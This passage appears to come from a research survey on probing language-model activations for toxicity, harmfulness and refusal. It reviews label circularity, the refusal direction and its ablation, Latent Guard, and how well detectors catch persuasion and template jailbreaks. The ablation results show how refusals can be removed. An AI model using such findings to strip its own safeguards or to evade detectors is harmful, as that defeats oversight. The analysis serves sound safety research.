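Detoxify also labelled the responses for these tests, so the "held-out" probes had different training texts but the same labeller. Their high AUCs are evidence that Detoxify's labels could still be decoded, but they don't establish that toxicity as people judge it could still be decoded.

Some of the findings don't depend on Detoxify being right. Perplexity on Wikipedia text was about 37 for all three trained models, so using probes didn't noticeably damage the model's general ability to predict text. Ten probes trained on different sets of 500 responses also had surprisingly different directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.25. Many directions can evidently predict the same labels fairly well, which is a reason not to treat any one of them as the model's toxicity direction.

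The missing comparison would have required only 2,000 human ratings, five for each of the 400 test responses that the four models produced between them. Those ratings could have shown whether Detoxify exaggerated its own advantage, although determining whether a gap of 3 or 4 points is real would take many more responses.

### A statistical test for circular features

In other fields, a model's inputs sometimes include the measurements that define the labels. Hagmann and Riezler (2021), in *False perfection in machine prediction*, give an example from intensive care. Doctors score liver failure from 0 to 4 using fixed cut-offs for bilirubin, a substance in the blood. If bilirubin is among a model's inputs, the model can predict the score almost perfectly by rediscovering the cut-offs. Such a model has learned nothing new about the disease, and it will fail on patients without a bilirubin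 measurement.

Their test for this problem uses generalised additive models, which add up a separate curve for each input (and, if necessary, for pairs of inputs):

prediction = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

For some kinds of label, a further function converts this sum into the prediction. The researcher fits one such model to every possible combination of inputs and measures how well each fits:

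D² = 1 − (deviance of the model) / (deviance of a model that always predicts the same value)

Deviance measures how badly a model fits, so a D² of 100% means a perfect fit. The researcher looks for the simplest model with a D² close to 100%, then adds the remaining inputs. If the curves for the added inputs are flat, those inputs contribute nothing, and the inputs in the simpler model are circular.

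In data from 620 patients, bilirubin alone gave a D² of 100%. Four other measurements gave 26% without bilirubin, and their curves went flat when bilirubin was included. The test also works on the predictions of a model whose workings are unknown. Hagmann and Riezler trained a neural network on 45 measurements, and it predicted the liver score with 98.1% accuracy. An additive model that included bilirubin reproduced the network's predictions with a D² of 99%, and the other inputs again contributed nothing.

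They found the same pattern in patent search, where the labels for how relevant one patent was to another came directly from citations. A neural network with access to the citations reached an F1 of 100%, while one without them reached 75.9%. When they set the citation inputs to zero in the test data, the first network's F1 fell to zero.

A probe trained on a classifier's labels is in a similar position, because T's label is a fixed function of the text and the activations encode much of the text's content. But a researcher can't apply the test directly to activations. An activation vector has thousands of numbers, so it's impossible to try every combination as one could with five inputs, and a single number in the vector rarely has a meaning as clear as a bilirubin level.

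An adapted version could use a few readable features of each text, such as the number of swear words, identity terms and uses of "you". If an additive model of these features explained nearly all of T's scores, a probe could agree with T by detecting little more than vocabulary. The researcher could then add the probe's output to the model as another input. A flat curve for that input would mean the probe contained no information about T's labels beyond those features.

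Hagmann and Riezler recommend keeping the measurements that define the labels out of the model's inputs. This isn't possible with a probe, because the classifier's labels and the activations both depend on the text. The researcher has to change the labels instead.

### Circular evaluation across a field

Hartmann and colleagues argue that toxicity research as a whole has become circular in this way. In their survey of 241 papers, 61 used Perspective to evaluate language models and 29 used it to filter training data. Another 50 used it to measure online discussion, 83 tested it as a toxicity detector, and 18 critiqued it.

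They describe a loop in which researchers used Perspective's scores as training labels, both for datasets and for methods that control what a language model writes. The researchers evaluated models trained on those labels against Perspective's scores, or on benchmarks labelled with Perspective, and then used Perspective to score the language models built with its labels.

An error can pass through every stage of such a loop because no person checks whether the text is toxic. If Perspective often flags a harmless phrase from some dialect, a developer who filters with Perspective removes much of the text containing that phrase from the language model's training data. A probe trained on Perspective's labels then learns to treat the phrase as toxic, and it is scored as correct because the test labels also come from Perspective.

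Human-labelled benchmarks are only a partly independent test of Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues point out that toxicity benchmarks usually follow the same rating scheme as Perspective's training data. Good results therefore show that Perspective follows the scheme, but not that the scheme captures toxicity well.

The argument is based on a literature search and qualitative evidence, without a measurement of how much circular evaluation has inflated results. The inflation probably varies a great deal, since a classifier that labels nearly all of a test set correctly can inflate a score only slightly.

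Vasquez (2026), in *Evaluation Sovereignty in Metadata-Driven Classification*, measured how much the source of the test labels matters when models assign subject labels to scientific documents. For detailed categories, F1 was about 0.54 on labels from the system that had supplied the training labels, but only about 0.03 on independently verified labels. Measures of ranking fell less, so the models had learned something useful about the documents even though their yes-or-no answers agreed poorly with the independent labels. A toxicity probe could fail in the same way, and a low F1 on human labels would then reflect a badly placed threshold or a different definition of toxicity more than a lack of information in the activations. Reporting AUC as well as F1 on the human labels would help separate these explanations.

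## Labels from the probed model's own refusals

A refusal label marks a request as "refused" if the probed model declined it and "accepted" if the model answered it. The label doesn't depend on any rater's or classifier's standard of harm. Someone still has to decide whether each response counts as a refusal, which is harder than it seems.

### From an answer to a label

To make the label, a researcher gives the model a prompt and classifies its answer. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) lists three common ways to classify it: searching for stock phrases, running a small classifier trained to recognise refusals, and asking a language model to judge.

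*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) counts an answer as a refusal if it contains any of 12 stock phrases, such as "I'm sorry", "As an AI" or "I cannot". Each model generated up to 512 tokens per answer, with the most likely token selected at each step.

They also used a shortcut that needs no answer. Each model tends to open its refusals with the same few tokens, so they added up the probabilities of those tokens at the start of the answer and took the log-odds:

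P = sum of the probabilities of the refusal tokens

refusal metric = log(P / (1 − P))

A score above zero means the model is more likely than not to open with one of those tokens. For Gemma 2B, the list contained only "I", as in "I cannot". This works if the model rarely opens a helpful answer with "I".

### Errors in classifying the answers

Phrase matching misses some refusals and wrongly counts some other answers as refusals. *sudoLLM* (2025) gives the example of a medical answer that begins "I am sorry to hear about the discomfort" and then gives advice, which a search for "sorry" would count as a refusal.

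Missed refusals can be far more common. For *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), two people labelled 200 answers from 32 models and agreed on 90.5% of them. A search for 31 stock phrases missed 41 of the 94 refusals, mostly because the model had declined indirectly, and wrongly flagged only about four of the other answers. A language model fine-tuned to judge refusals did much better, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.80 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), almost the same as the 0.81 between the two people. A probe trained on the phrase-matched labels would learn to classify indirect refusals as acceptance.

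Phrase matching works better on some models than on others. *SCANS* (2024) found it close to human judgements for Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 7B, two early chat models. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) tested it on answers to the 450 XSTest prompts. Where the three annotators agreed, phrase matching gave the same label 90.0% of the time, compared with 96.3% for WildGuard, a trained classifier.

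Those figures exclude 49 answers on which the annotators disagreed. In one, a model wrote that it couldn't give specific advice on killing bed bugs and then offered general information. WildGuard matched the majority on 89.5% of all 450 answers, so it must have done so on only about a third of the disputed ones. Random guessing would have done better on those 49, which suggests that WildGuard consistently tends to label partial answers as refusals, although Joad and colleagues attribute the mismatches to ambiguous answers rather than systematic errors.

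A judge's instructions can determine how such cases are labeled, but these instructions vary between papers. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) tells its judge to count an answer as a refusal if it redirects the user to a legal alternative without fulfilling the request. The same redirection could easily count as acceptance in *sudoLLM*, which tells its judge to count any attempt to answer as acceptance.

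Some researchers also want to know why a model declined. In *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024), the best language model agreed with the majority of human labellers on the type of refusal only 52.1% of the time, though chance was 6.25%. The judge in *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) correctly identified the reason for 72 of 77 refusals. Better judges probably explain some of the improvement, but the categories also seem to have been clearer, since the two human coders agreed on every reason.

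### One prompt, several answers

A model can refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) compared answers to the same prompts across five random seeds. At temperature 1, a common setting for varied answers, 12% to 24% of prompts switched between refusal and acceptance, depending on the model. Even at temperature 0, where the answer should always be the same, 5% to 12% switched. Some switches were caused by the judge that labeled the answers, including at least 9 of the 81 for Qwen 2.5.

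Random sampling limits the accuracy of any probe that uses activations from before the answer starts, because those activations are the same whichever answer the model samples. If a model refuses a prompt 70% of the time, no such probe can predict a single sampled label for that prompt with more than 70% accuracy. A researcher can avoid most of this problem by sampling many answers and using the share of refusals as the label.

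Changes to the set-up can alter the labels too. When Zhao and colleagues deleted the template tokens, refusals fell in Llama 2 (from 100% to 85.3%) and Qwen2 (from 98% to 81.3%), as they did in Llama 3. A refusal label therefore applies to a model with a particular system prompt, template and sampling settings, and a researcher who changes any of them needs to regenerate the labels.

### Predicting an output the model is about to produce

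When refusal itself is the target, the labels contain no errors about harm, because harm isn't what they describe. But high accuracy can then be almost automatic. A model scores each possible next token t from the vector h at its last layer, after a rescaling step:

logit(t) = u(t)·h

Here u(t) is a fixed vector for the token, so the expression has the same form as a linear probe. A probe on the last layer, at the last token before the answer, could use the vector for "Sorry" as its weights and predict many refusals. It would detect only that the model was about to write "Sorry", which generating one more token would also show.

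Arditi and colleagues excluded the last fifth of each model's layers from their search for a similar reason. A probe that predicts refusal from a middle layer is more informative because the model still has many steps of computation left. But the probe might be detecting a cause of refusal, such as violent wording, rather than a decision to refuse, so the comparison with a text-only classifier is still needed.

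### The refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues found a "refusal direction" in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, which is the best-known result in this area. For each model, they computed the difference in mean activations between 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions at every layer and every template token after the instruction. Each difference was a candidate direction.

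They tested each candidate on 32 harmful and 32 harmless instructions. On the harmful ones, they removed the direction from the model's activations at every layer and token:

x′ = x − (r·x)r

where r is the direction scaled to length 1. They chose the candidate that lowered the refusal metric most, provided that adding it to activations for harmless instructions raised their average metric above zero. Removing it also had to leave the model's predictions on harmless instructions almost unchanged.

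For Llama 3 8B, removing the direction cut the share of answers with a refusal phrase from 95% to 1%, and the share that a safety classifier judged safe from 97% to 15%. Some answers were therefore judged safe even though they contained no refusal phrase. When asked for a bomb tutorial, for example, a modified Gemma model gave a harmless recipe based on baking soda and citric acid. Adding the direction caused refusals, and one model declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

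These experiments are strong evidence that the direction affects refusal, but Arditi and colleagues computed it from dataset-of-origin labels, not refusal labels. The harmful instructions came from three collections of harmful requests (AdvBench, MaliciousInstruct and TDC2023), and the harmless ones came from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. The team used the models' behaviour only afterwards, to choose among the candidate directions and to filter the validation and test prompts. They dropped harmful prompts that a model seemed likely to accept and harmless ones that it seemed likely to refuse.

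The name "refusal direction" therefore describes what the vector does when someone adds or removes it. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that it could represent "harm" or "danger" instead, and their results give some reason to think so. They took directions from four chat models and tested them in the corresponding base models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions or refuse. Harmful prompts still scored high on these directions, and harmless ones scored low. Arditi and colleagues conclude that safety training uses a representation that already exists. That representation could be of harm, or partly of stylistic differences between Alpaca and the other collections.

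### Which prompts were contrasted

Later researchers have used the same name for directions made from different labels. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) contrasts AdvBench with Alpaca, much as Arditi and colleagues did. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) contrasts BeaverTails prompts that the model refused with ones it didn't. Joad and colleagues used one kind of contrast to compute directions and another to find features with sparse autoencoders.

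| Study | Positive prompts | Negative prompts | What decides the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arditi and colleagues | 128 from three harmful collections | 128 from Alpaca | Collection |
| *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* | 450 from AdvBench | 450 from Alpaca | Collection |
| Joad and colleagues, directions | 32 that a dataset marks as calling for refusal | 32 benign | Dataset's annotations |
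| Joad and colleagues, features | Harmful and refused | Benign and accepted | Annotations and behaviour |
| *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* | Refused | Not refused | Behaviour |

Only *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* defines its contrast by the model's behaviour alone. Both groups of prompts come from BeaverTails, so differences between datasets can't explain the direction. Harmfulness probably still contributes to it, because a model is likely to refuse the more harmful prompts more often.

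### More than one kind of refusal

Joad and colleagues computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of prompt. Some called for refusal on safety grounds, while others were incomplete, asked for something the model couldn't do, or treated it as a person. In Gemma-2-9B, the directions for hate speech and for help with crime were almost the same, with a cosine similarity of 0.92. The directions for general safety refusals and for incomplete requests had a similarity of only 0.13.

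Removing a safety direction stopped Gemma from refusing requests for hate speech and for help with crime, but it still declined 45% of the requests that treated it as a person. A probe trained on a single "refused" label for all of these requests has to combine several distinct patterns, some of them unrelated to harm.

Adding any of the 11 directions, by contrast, made Gemma refuse more prompts, both harmful and benign, and the directions differed mainly in the reason Gemma gave for refusing. *Minionese* (2026) describes related work by Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), who found families of directions that can control refusal. Changing a model's refusals with one direction is therefore poor evidence that the model has only one such direction.

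The choice of examples also matters, even when the label is the same. Joad and colleagues built directions from short questions that the model had clearly refused. Removing these directions from Gemma eliminated refusals on an average of 79% of test prompts, compared with 2% for a direction built from general WildGuardMix prompts. On Qwen-7B the figures were 51% and 13%. Clearer refusals may make better labels, although the selected prompts also differed from the general ones in length, form and subject.

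### MULI, with labels from another source

In *Toxicity Detection for Free*, Hu, Piet and colleagues (2024) used signs of refusal as the input to a detector and took the labels from elsewhere. They call prompts "toxic" if they may lead to harmful answers, a meaning closer to harmfulness than to Jigsaw's toxicity. They reasoned that even when a model answers such a prompt, it may have had an unusually high probability of refusing.

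They first tested this on 100 toxic and 100 benign prompts from ToxicChat. They sampled 100 answers from Llama 2 for each prompt and used the share of refusals as a score. With the best threshold, the score matched the ToxicChat labels 80.5% of the time. The logit for "Sorry" as the first word matched them 81.0% of the time, without any sampling.

Their full method, MULI (Moderation Using LLM Introspection), uses the probabilities of every possible first token. It converts them to log-odds, standardises them, and trains a logistic regression with a penalty that pushes most weights towards zero:

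loss = Σ CE(y, p) + λ Σ |wᵢ|

Here CE is cross-entropy, p is the predicted probability and y is the dataset's toxicity label. Training doesn't use whether Llama 2 actually refused the prompt, so the detector can learn to discount signs of refusal that often accompany harmless prompts. It doesn't always succeed, and one of its highest-scoring false alarms was "Tell me something risque", which ToxicChat labels as benign.

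With a threshold that flagged 0.1% of benign prompts, MULI caught 42.5% of the toxic prompts in ToxicChat. Llama Guard, a separate safety model, caught 5.3%. MULI had an advantage because its training prompts also came from ToxicChat, but it still caught 33.4% after training on another dataset. Meyoyan and Del Corro compared MULI with probes on the activations of Llama-3.2-3B, using WildGuardMix. MULI reached an F1 of 83.8% and their best probe reached 88.6%, so the activations contain useful information that the first-token probabilities leave out or make harder to use.

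Hu and colleagues suggest that MULI relies partly on the model's intention to refuse. The learned weights give mixed support. In the version trained on all the ToxicChat data, "Cannot" and "Unable" were among the 1% of tokens that most strongly indicated toxicity, but "Sorry" ranked below most other tokens, in a range where weights are usually close to zero.

Results from GPT-2, which was not trained to refuse, also suggest that refusal is only part of the explanation. A MULI detector built on GPT-2 had an area under the precision-recall curve of 63%, compared with about 7% for random guessing. The Llama 2 version reached 91%. First-token probabilities evidently carry information about a prompt's subject even in a model with no tendency to refuse. Refusal training may account for much of Llama 2's advantage, but Llama 2 is also far larger and more capable.

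### Refusal as a stand-in for harmfulness

Using refusal labels as harmfulness labels produces two kinds of error. A harmless request that the model refuses gets the label "harmful", and a harmful request that it accepts gets the label "harmless". If a share π of the prompts is harmful, the model accepts a share c of the harmful prompts, and it refuses a share o of the harmless ones, then:

share of wrong labels = πc + (1 − π)o

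*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports that Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 complied with about 70% of a harmful benchmark. If half of a dataset were harmful prompts like these and the model accepted all the harmless ones, 35% of the labels would be wrong, and a probe trained on them would tend to miss harmful requests. Llama 2, by contrast, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts in XSTest. If half of a dataset were safe prompts like these and the model refused everything harmful, 19% of the labels would be wrong, and a probe trained on them would tend to raise false alarms.

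In their first experiment, Hu and colleagues sampled one Llama 2 answer per prompt, and the model's refusals matched the ToxicChat labels only 78% of the time. They identified refusals by searching for refusal phrases, which may have caused some of the mismatches.

Many of these errors, such as refusals of harmless questions that contain "kill", are predictable from the wording, so a probe would probably copy them.

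The same labels are correct if the probe is meant to detect refusal. A developer who wants to predict or reduce unnecessary refusals needs the harmless prompts that the model refused, and discarding them as errors would remove examples of that behaviour.

Many researchers avoid the conflict by keeping only harmful prompts that the model refused and harmless ones that it accepted, as Joad and colleagues did when looking for refusal features. This removes both kinds of error, but it also makes the harmfulness and refusal labels identical on every remaining prompt. A probe trained on this data could learn either property, and we can't tell which from its accuracy on similar data. To separate the two properties, Zhao and colleagues had to examine the prompts that this filter removes.

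### Base models

Refusal labels work poorly for most base models because these models have learned only to continue text. As Arditi and colleagues point out, a base model may respond to a question with another question. If almost none of its outputs are refusals, a probe has almost no positive examples to learn from.

The few refusals are also hard to recognise. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) measured how often a Gemma base model refused harmless XSTest prompts. The rate was 0.4% by phrase matching, which would be one answer out of 250, and 3.2% by the safety classifier Llama Guard 3, which would be eight. According to the paper, base models don't reliably use the stock phrases that chat models learn.

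Some recent base models often refuse when the prompt looks like a conversation. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) gave Olmo-3-7B-Base XSTest prompts as plain text with the user and assistant turns labeled. The model refused 56.3% of the unsafe prompts and 5.5% of the safe ones, possibly because its training data included chatbot conversations. That is enough refusals to train a refusal probe, but using them as harmfulness labels would mislabel about 22% of the XSTest prompts. The labels could also change with a different text format.

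A researcher could instead run the prompts through the chat version of the model and use the chat version's refusals to label the base model's activations. The chat version would then serve as an outside classifier, so the probe could not show whether the base model's activations predict the base model's own refusals.

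## Using cases where labels disagree to find out what a probe tracks

To find out whether a probe has learned harmfulness or refusal, a researcher needs prompts on which the two labels differ, meaning harmful prompts that the model answered and harmless prompts that it refused. The same reasoning applies to any two labellers, such as a toxicity classifier and a panel of raters.

### The disagreement test

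A researcher labels the same items in two ways, trains a probe on one set of labels, and scores it on the disagreement set, the items whose two labels differ. In an invented example, one label records whether each of 1,000 prompts is harmful, and the other records whether the model refused it.

| | Refused | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 400 | 100 |
| Harmless | 50 | 450 |

The harmfulness and refusal labels agree on 850 prompts and differ on 150. A probe that perfectly tracks one set of labels scores 100% on that set and 85% on the other. Many researchers would call 85% a success, so someone who tested a refusal probe only on harmfulness labels could easily conclude that it detects harm. But a perfect refusal probe and a perfect harmfulness probe give opposite answers on all 150 prompts where the labels differ.

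Real probes usually fall somewhere in between. Let d be the share of prompts that are disputed, and a the share of those on which the probe sides with the harmfulness labels. The other prompts count equally towards both scores, so:

(accuracy on harmfulness labels) − (accuracy on refusal labels) = d(2a − 1)

Suppose a probe scores 93% against the harmfulness labels and 84% against the refusal labels, and the two sets of labels disagree on 15% of prompts (d = 0.15). The small gap of nine points means that the probe matched the harmfulness label on four out of five disputed prompts (a = 0.8).

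Reporting the two kinds of disputed prompt separately is important because a probe that called all 150 "harmful" would match the harmfulness labels on 100, or 67%, without distinguishing between the two kinds. AUC avoids this problem if accepted harmful prompts count as positives and refused harmless ones as negatives. It is then 1 for a perfect harmfulness probe, 0 for a perfect refusal probe, and about 0.5 for a probe that can't separate the two groups.

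Label errors also matter far more on the disagreement set than on the full dataset. Suppose 30 of the 100 accepted "harmful" prompts are really harmless. These errors affect 3% of the dataset, but a probe that tracked true harmfulness perfectly would match the harmfulness labels on only 120 of the 150 disputed prompts, or 80%. Researchers should therefore check the labels of disputed prompts before drawing conclusions from them.

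The result also depends on whether the training data include prompts where the harmfulness and refusal labels disagree. If they don't, the two sets of labels are identical during training, and the test shows which property the probe tracks by default. If they do, training on one set of labels teaches the probe to track that property rather than the other, and success on new prompts where the labels disagree shows that the property can be decoded separately. Both properties can pass this second test on the same activations, so a probe that tracks harmfulness by default doesn't show that the activations lack information about refusal.

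### Testing a classifier's labels against human ones

For toxicity, a researcher could take comments that people have rated, score them with a classifier, and train one probe on each set of labels. Suppose the classifier and the raters disagree on 100 held-out comments. Suppose also that the probe trained on the classifier's labels agrees with the raters' labels on 10 of those comments, and the probe trained on the raters' labels agrees with them on 75. The two probes are of the same type and use the same texts and activations, so the difference must come from the labels. The probe trained on the classifier's labels has learned most of the classifier's departures from human judgement, even though the activations contain enough information to avoid many of them.

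If the human-labelled probe had also matched the raters on only 10 of the 100 comments, the explanation would be less clear. The activations might lack the information needed to predict the raters' labels, or that information might be hard to extract with a linear probe. Many of the comments could also be borderline, and a new panel might well have agreed with the classifier on them. Keeping only comments on which at least eight in ten raters agreed would remove most of these.

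Splitting the disputed comments by type can show which of the classifier's mistakes the probe reproduces. If, among these comments, the probe matches the classifier mainly on harmless ones that contain identity terms, it has probably learned the classifier's bias about those terms. Researchers could run this test on Civil Comments without collecting new ratings, because Hartmann and colleagues' release includes Perspective scores for it.

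### Harmfulness and refusal at two token positions

Zhao and colleagues applied the idea to harmfulness and refusal in three chat models: Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. At each layer, they averaged the activations of refused harmful prompts to get one centre and those of accepted harmless prompts to get another. They did this at the last token of the user's instruction and again at the last token of the template that follows it. For a disputed prompt with activation h, they then calculated:

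s = cos(h, centre of refused harmful) − cos(h, centre of accepted harmless)

If the two cosine similarities are 0.7 and 0.6, their difference, s, is 0.1, and the prompt is closer to the refused harmful prompts. The centres include no prompts whose labels disagree, so the labels can't have determined which property the method tracks.

| Disputed prompts | Closer centre at the end of the instruction | Closer centre at the end of the template |
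|---|---|---|
| Accepted harmful | Refused harmful | Accepted harmless |
| Refused harmless | Accepted harmless | Refused harmful |

The grouping therefore followed harmfulness at the end of the instruction and refusal at the end of the template. The refusal pattern appeared in early layers of Llama 3 and Qwen2 but only in later layers of Llama 2. Zhao and colleagues also checked the two tokens before these positions and the tokens between them. The last token of the instruction was the only position where both kinds of disputed prompt fell on the side that matched their harmfulness in all three models.

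These results are averages over many prompts. To score individual prompts, the team averaged s over all layers and called the result the model's "belief" about harmfulness or refusal, depending on the token position. On Llama 2, refused harmless prompts had clearly negative harmfulness scores, and many but not all accepted harmful prompts had positive scores.

Zhao and colleagues call the difference between the two centres at the end of the instruction the harmfulness direction, and the difference at the end of the template the refusal direction. They computed both mainly from refused harmful prompts and accepted harmless ones, so the names come from how disputed prompts behaved at each position, not from different sets of labels.

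On Llama 2, the two directions had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.1. For comparison, the activations of new refused prompts had an average similarity of 0.57 with the refusal direction, and those of accepted prompts averaged −0.14. The low similarity between the directions fits with two separate representations, but it isn't strong evidence by itself, because one direction comes from activations on the user's words and the other from activations on a fixed marker, and these could differ for many reasons.

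A cosine similarity between two directions is hard to interpret without a baseline from the same model and token position. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) found that activations in four models effectively use only 8 to 15 dimensions at the template token where models commit to an answer, although the vectors contain thousands of numbers. The paper argues that a model's architecture therefore favours a low similarity between a direction for content and a direction for the decision. Two directions measured at that token can also look similar by chance. On OLMo-3-7B, the 95th percentile for chance similarity was 0.41, compared with 0.07 in a test of a single direction elsewhere in the same paper.

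### The reply inversion task

Adding either direction to the activations of harmless prompts can make a model refuse them. At the best layer, Llama 3 refused 94% of the prompts with the harmfulness direction added and 100% with the refusal direction added. The harmfulness direction was much less effective on the other two models. Since both directions can cause refusals, counting refusals doesn't show whether they do different things.

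Zhao and colleagues therefore designed a task in which the two directions should have opposite effects:

1. Put a harmless instruction after the words "User wants to", then ask whether the prompt could cause harm. Tell the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise.
2. Run the model without any changes. It should answer "No".
3. Add the harmfulness direction to the activations of the tokens before the question. If this makes the instruction seem harmful, the answer should change to "Certainly".
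4. In a separate run, add the refusal direction. If this only makes the model more inclined to refuse, the answer should stay "No".
5. Repeat the test with harmful instructions, subtracting the directions instead of adding them.

The results on Qwen2 mostly fitted these predictions:

| Instruction | Change to the activations | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Add harmfulness direction | Began to change from "No" to "Certainly" |
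| Harmless | Add refusal direction | Generally stayed "No" |
| Harmless | Subtract refusal direction | Tended to become "Certainly" |
| Harmful | Subtract harmfulness direction | Changed from "Certainly" to "No" |
| Harmful | Subtract refusal direction | Did not change to "No" |

The third row shows that an answer of "Certainly" doesn't always mean the model has judged the instruction harmful. Subtracting the refusal direction shouldn't make a harmless instruction seem harmful, so it probably just made the model more likely to give an affirmative answer. The harmfulness direction doesn't seem to be simply a "say yes" direction, although that would explain the first and fourth rows. Adding it to ordinary prompts made the models refuse, and a "say yes" direction should do the opposite, so the two experiments together are much better evidence than either alone.

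The comparison is flawed because the team added the two directions in different places, which could explain some of the difference between the directions. Adding the refusal direction only to the tokens before the question had almost no effect, so they added it to every input token, including the template. They also used different wording for Llama 3, because the smaller models sometimes ignored the question and responded to the original instruction.

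Zhao and colleagues saw similar results with two other wordings of the question and on Llama 3. All three models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the team cautions that the findings may not hold for larger ones.

Another experiment by Zhao and colleagues suggests that "harmfulness" is not a single direction. They computed a separate direction for each risk category in the CatQA dataset and subtracted it from the model's activations on requests involving hate, harassment or violence. On Qwen2, subtracting the direction from the same category changed the answer to "No" every time, but so did subtracting the one for adult content. The direction for political campaigning changed the answer only 32% of the time, and the average of all the category directions changed it 52% of the time. The model may represent several kinds of harm separately, or each direction may include the topic of the requests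 as well as their harmfulness.

### Latent Guard

Zhao and colleagues turned the harmfulness score into a detector called Latent Guard. It averages the score over all layers at the end of the instruction and classifies the prompt as harmful if the average is positive. It needs only 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples to compute the centres and, like other probes, adds almost no computation.

They compared Latent Guard with Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to recognise unsafe prompts. For each chat model, they tested both detectors on prompts that the model had mishandled, including three kinds of jailbreak that had succeeded against it. The first number in each cell is Latent Guard's accuracy and the second is Llama Guard's, both in per cent.

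| Test prompts | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks with added text | 100.0 / 100.0 | 91.0 / 99.2 | 100.0 / 97.8 |
| Jailbreaks that use persuasion | 41.6 / 0.0 | 65.0 / 6.8 | 75.0 / 17.8 |
| Jailbreaks that use a template | 100.0 / 76.0 | 100.0 / 50.0 | 53.5 / 91.4 |
| Refused harmless prompts | 100.0 / 84.4 | 78.5 / 50.0 | 91.6 / 50.0 |
| Accepted harmful prompts | 93.9 / 45.5 | 59.3 / 37.3 | 54.6 / 59.4 |

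Latent Guard did better in 11 of the 15 comparisons and tied in one. It did worse on jailbreaks with added text for Llama 3, and on template jailbreaks and accepted harmful prompts for Qwen2. On the template jailbreaks, it scored 53.5% against 91.4%.

The last two rows form a disagreement set, and a detector that copied the model's refusals would score 0% on both. Latent Guard's average across the two rows is 97% on Llama 2, 69% on Llama 3 and 73% on Qwen2, compared with 50% for guessing, so its harmfulness score clearly isn't just a copy of refusal. But Latent Guard classified 45% of Qwen2's accepted harmful prompts as harmless, so the pattern in the averages has many exceptions.

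Latent Guard also had an advantage in this comparison because some of the examples used for its centres came from the same datasets as the test prompts. The harmless examples included XSTest prompts that the model had accepted, and the refused harmless test prompts also came from XSTest. The harmful examples included refused prompts from Sorry-Bench, a collection of requests that models are supposed to decline. Zhao and colleagues added these because doing so improved performance, but the accepted harmful test prompts also came from Sorry-Bench.

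On ToxicChat, a dataset from a different source, Latent Guard did worse:

| Detector | Safe prompts classified correctly | Unsafe prompts classified correctly | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 92.6% | 47.2% | 69.9% |
| Latent Guard on Llama 3 | 83.5% | 31.7% | 57.6% |
| Latent Guard on Qwen2 | 80.1% | 34.0% | 57.1% |
| Latent Guard on Llama 2 | 35.3% | 72.7% | 54.0% |

The averages for Latent Guard are only slightly better than guessing. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, the Qwen2 version detected between 20% and 51% of unsafe texts, depending on the category. Its detection rates rose to between 83% and 95% after the team added a small number of examples from the same dataset to the harmful centre. The original centre seems to have captured the kinds of harm in its examples better than harm in general.

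Without extra examples, the Llama 2 version detected between 79.8% and 94.1% of unsafe texts in the moderation dataset, depending on the category. Zhao and colleagues suggest that Llama 2 represents different kinds of harm more similarly. A simpler explanation is that this version flags too many texts, since it also flagged almost two thirds of the safe prompts in ToxicChat. The moderation results don't count false alarms, so we can't use them to tell which explanation is right.

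A detector that relies on refusal has a different weakness. *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026) tested one that used only the probabilities of tokens from common refusal phrases. The detector caught 96% of harmful queries on Mistral-7B and 94% on Qwen2-7B, but it also flagged 39% and 46% of the benign ones.

### Problems with the labels

The harmfulness labels in Zhao and colleagues' study come largely from the source of each prompt. The refused harmful prompts came from AdvBench and JailbreakBench, two collections of harmful requests, and the accepted harmless ones came from Alpaca and XSTest. The centres of the two groups could therefore differ in style and topic as well as harmfulness, which is also a risk with other dataset-of-origin labels.

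This matters most for the accepted harmful prompts. Under the normal template, the models refused almost everything in AdvBench and JailbreakBench, so the team added prompts from Sorry-Bench. According to the appendix, accepted harmful prompts were easier to find for the end of the instruction, because the models refuse less often without the template. This suggests that the two positions were tested with different prompts. If more of the accepted prompts tested at the end of the instruction came from AdvBench, they may have fallen near the refused harmful centre partly because they came from the same collection as the refused prompts. In the main text, "accepted" normally refers to the standard template, so it's unclear how large this problem is.

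The refused harmless prompts give better evidence. They all came from XSTest, and they fell on the harmless side at the end of the instruction but on the refused side at the end of the template. The team probably used the same prompts at both positions, and if so, the prompts' wording and source can't explain the change.

Sorry-Bench also includes some requests whose harmfulness is debatable. Joad and colleagues list "potentially inappropriate topics" and "unqualified professional advice" among the benchmark's four broad groups. Models are more likely to answer borderline requests, so these probably make up a larger share of the accepted harmful prompts than of Sorry-Bench as a whole. Human ratings of the disputed prompts would show how many of them people consider harmful.

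The refusal labels also contain errors, because Zhao and colleagues assigned them by searching the answers for stock phrases. If a model declined a harmful request in other words, the search would count the request as accepted. At the end of the instruction, the activations for such a prompt should fall near the centre of those for refused harmful prompts, whether they encode harmfulness or refusal. The mislabelled prompt would therefore wrongly look like evidence that they encode harmfulness. The same error would weaken the pattern the team found at the end of the template, so it can't explain that part of the result.

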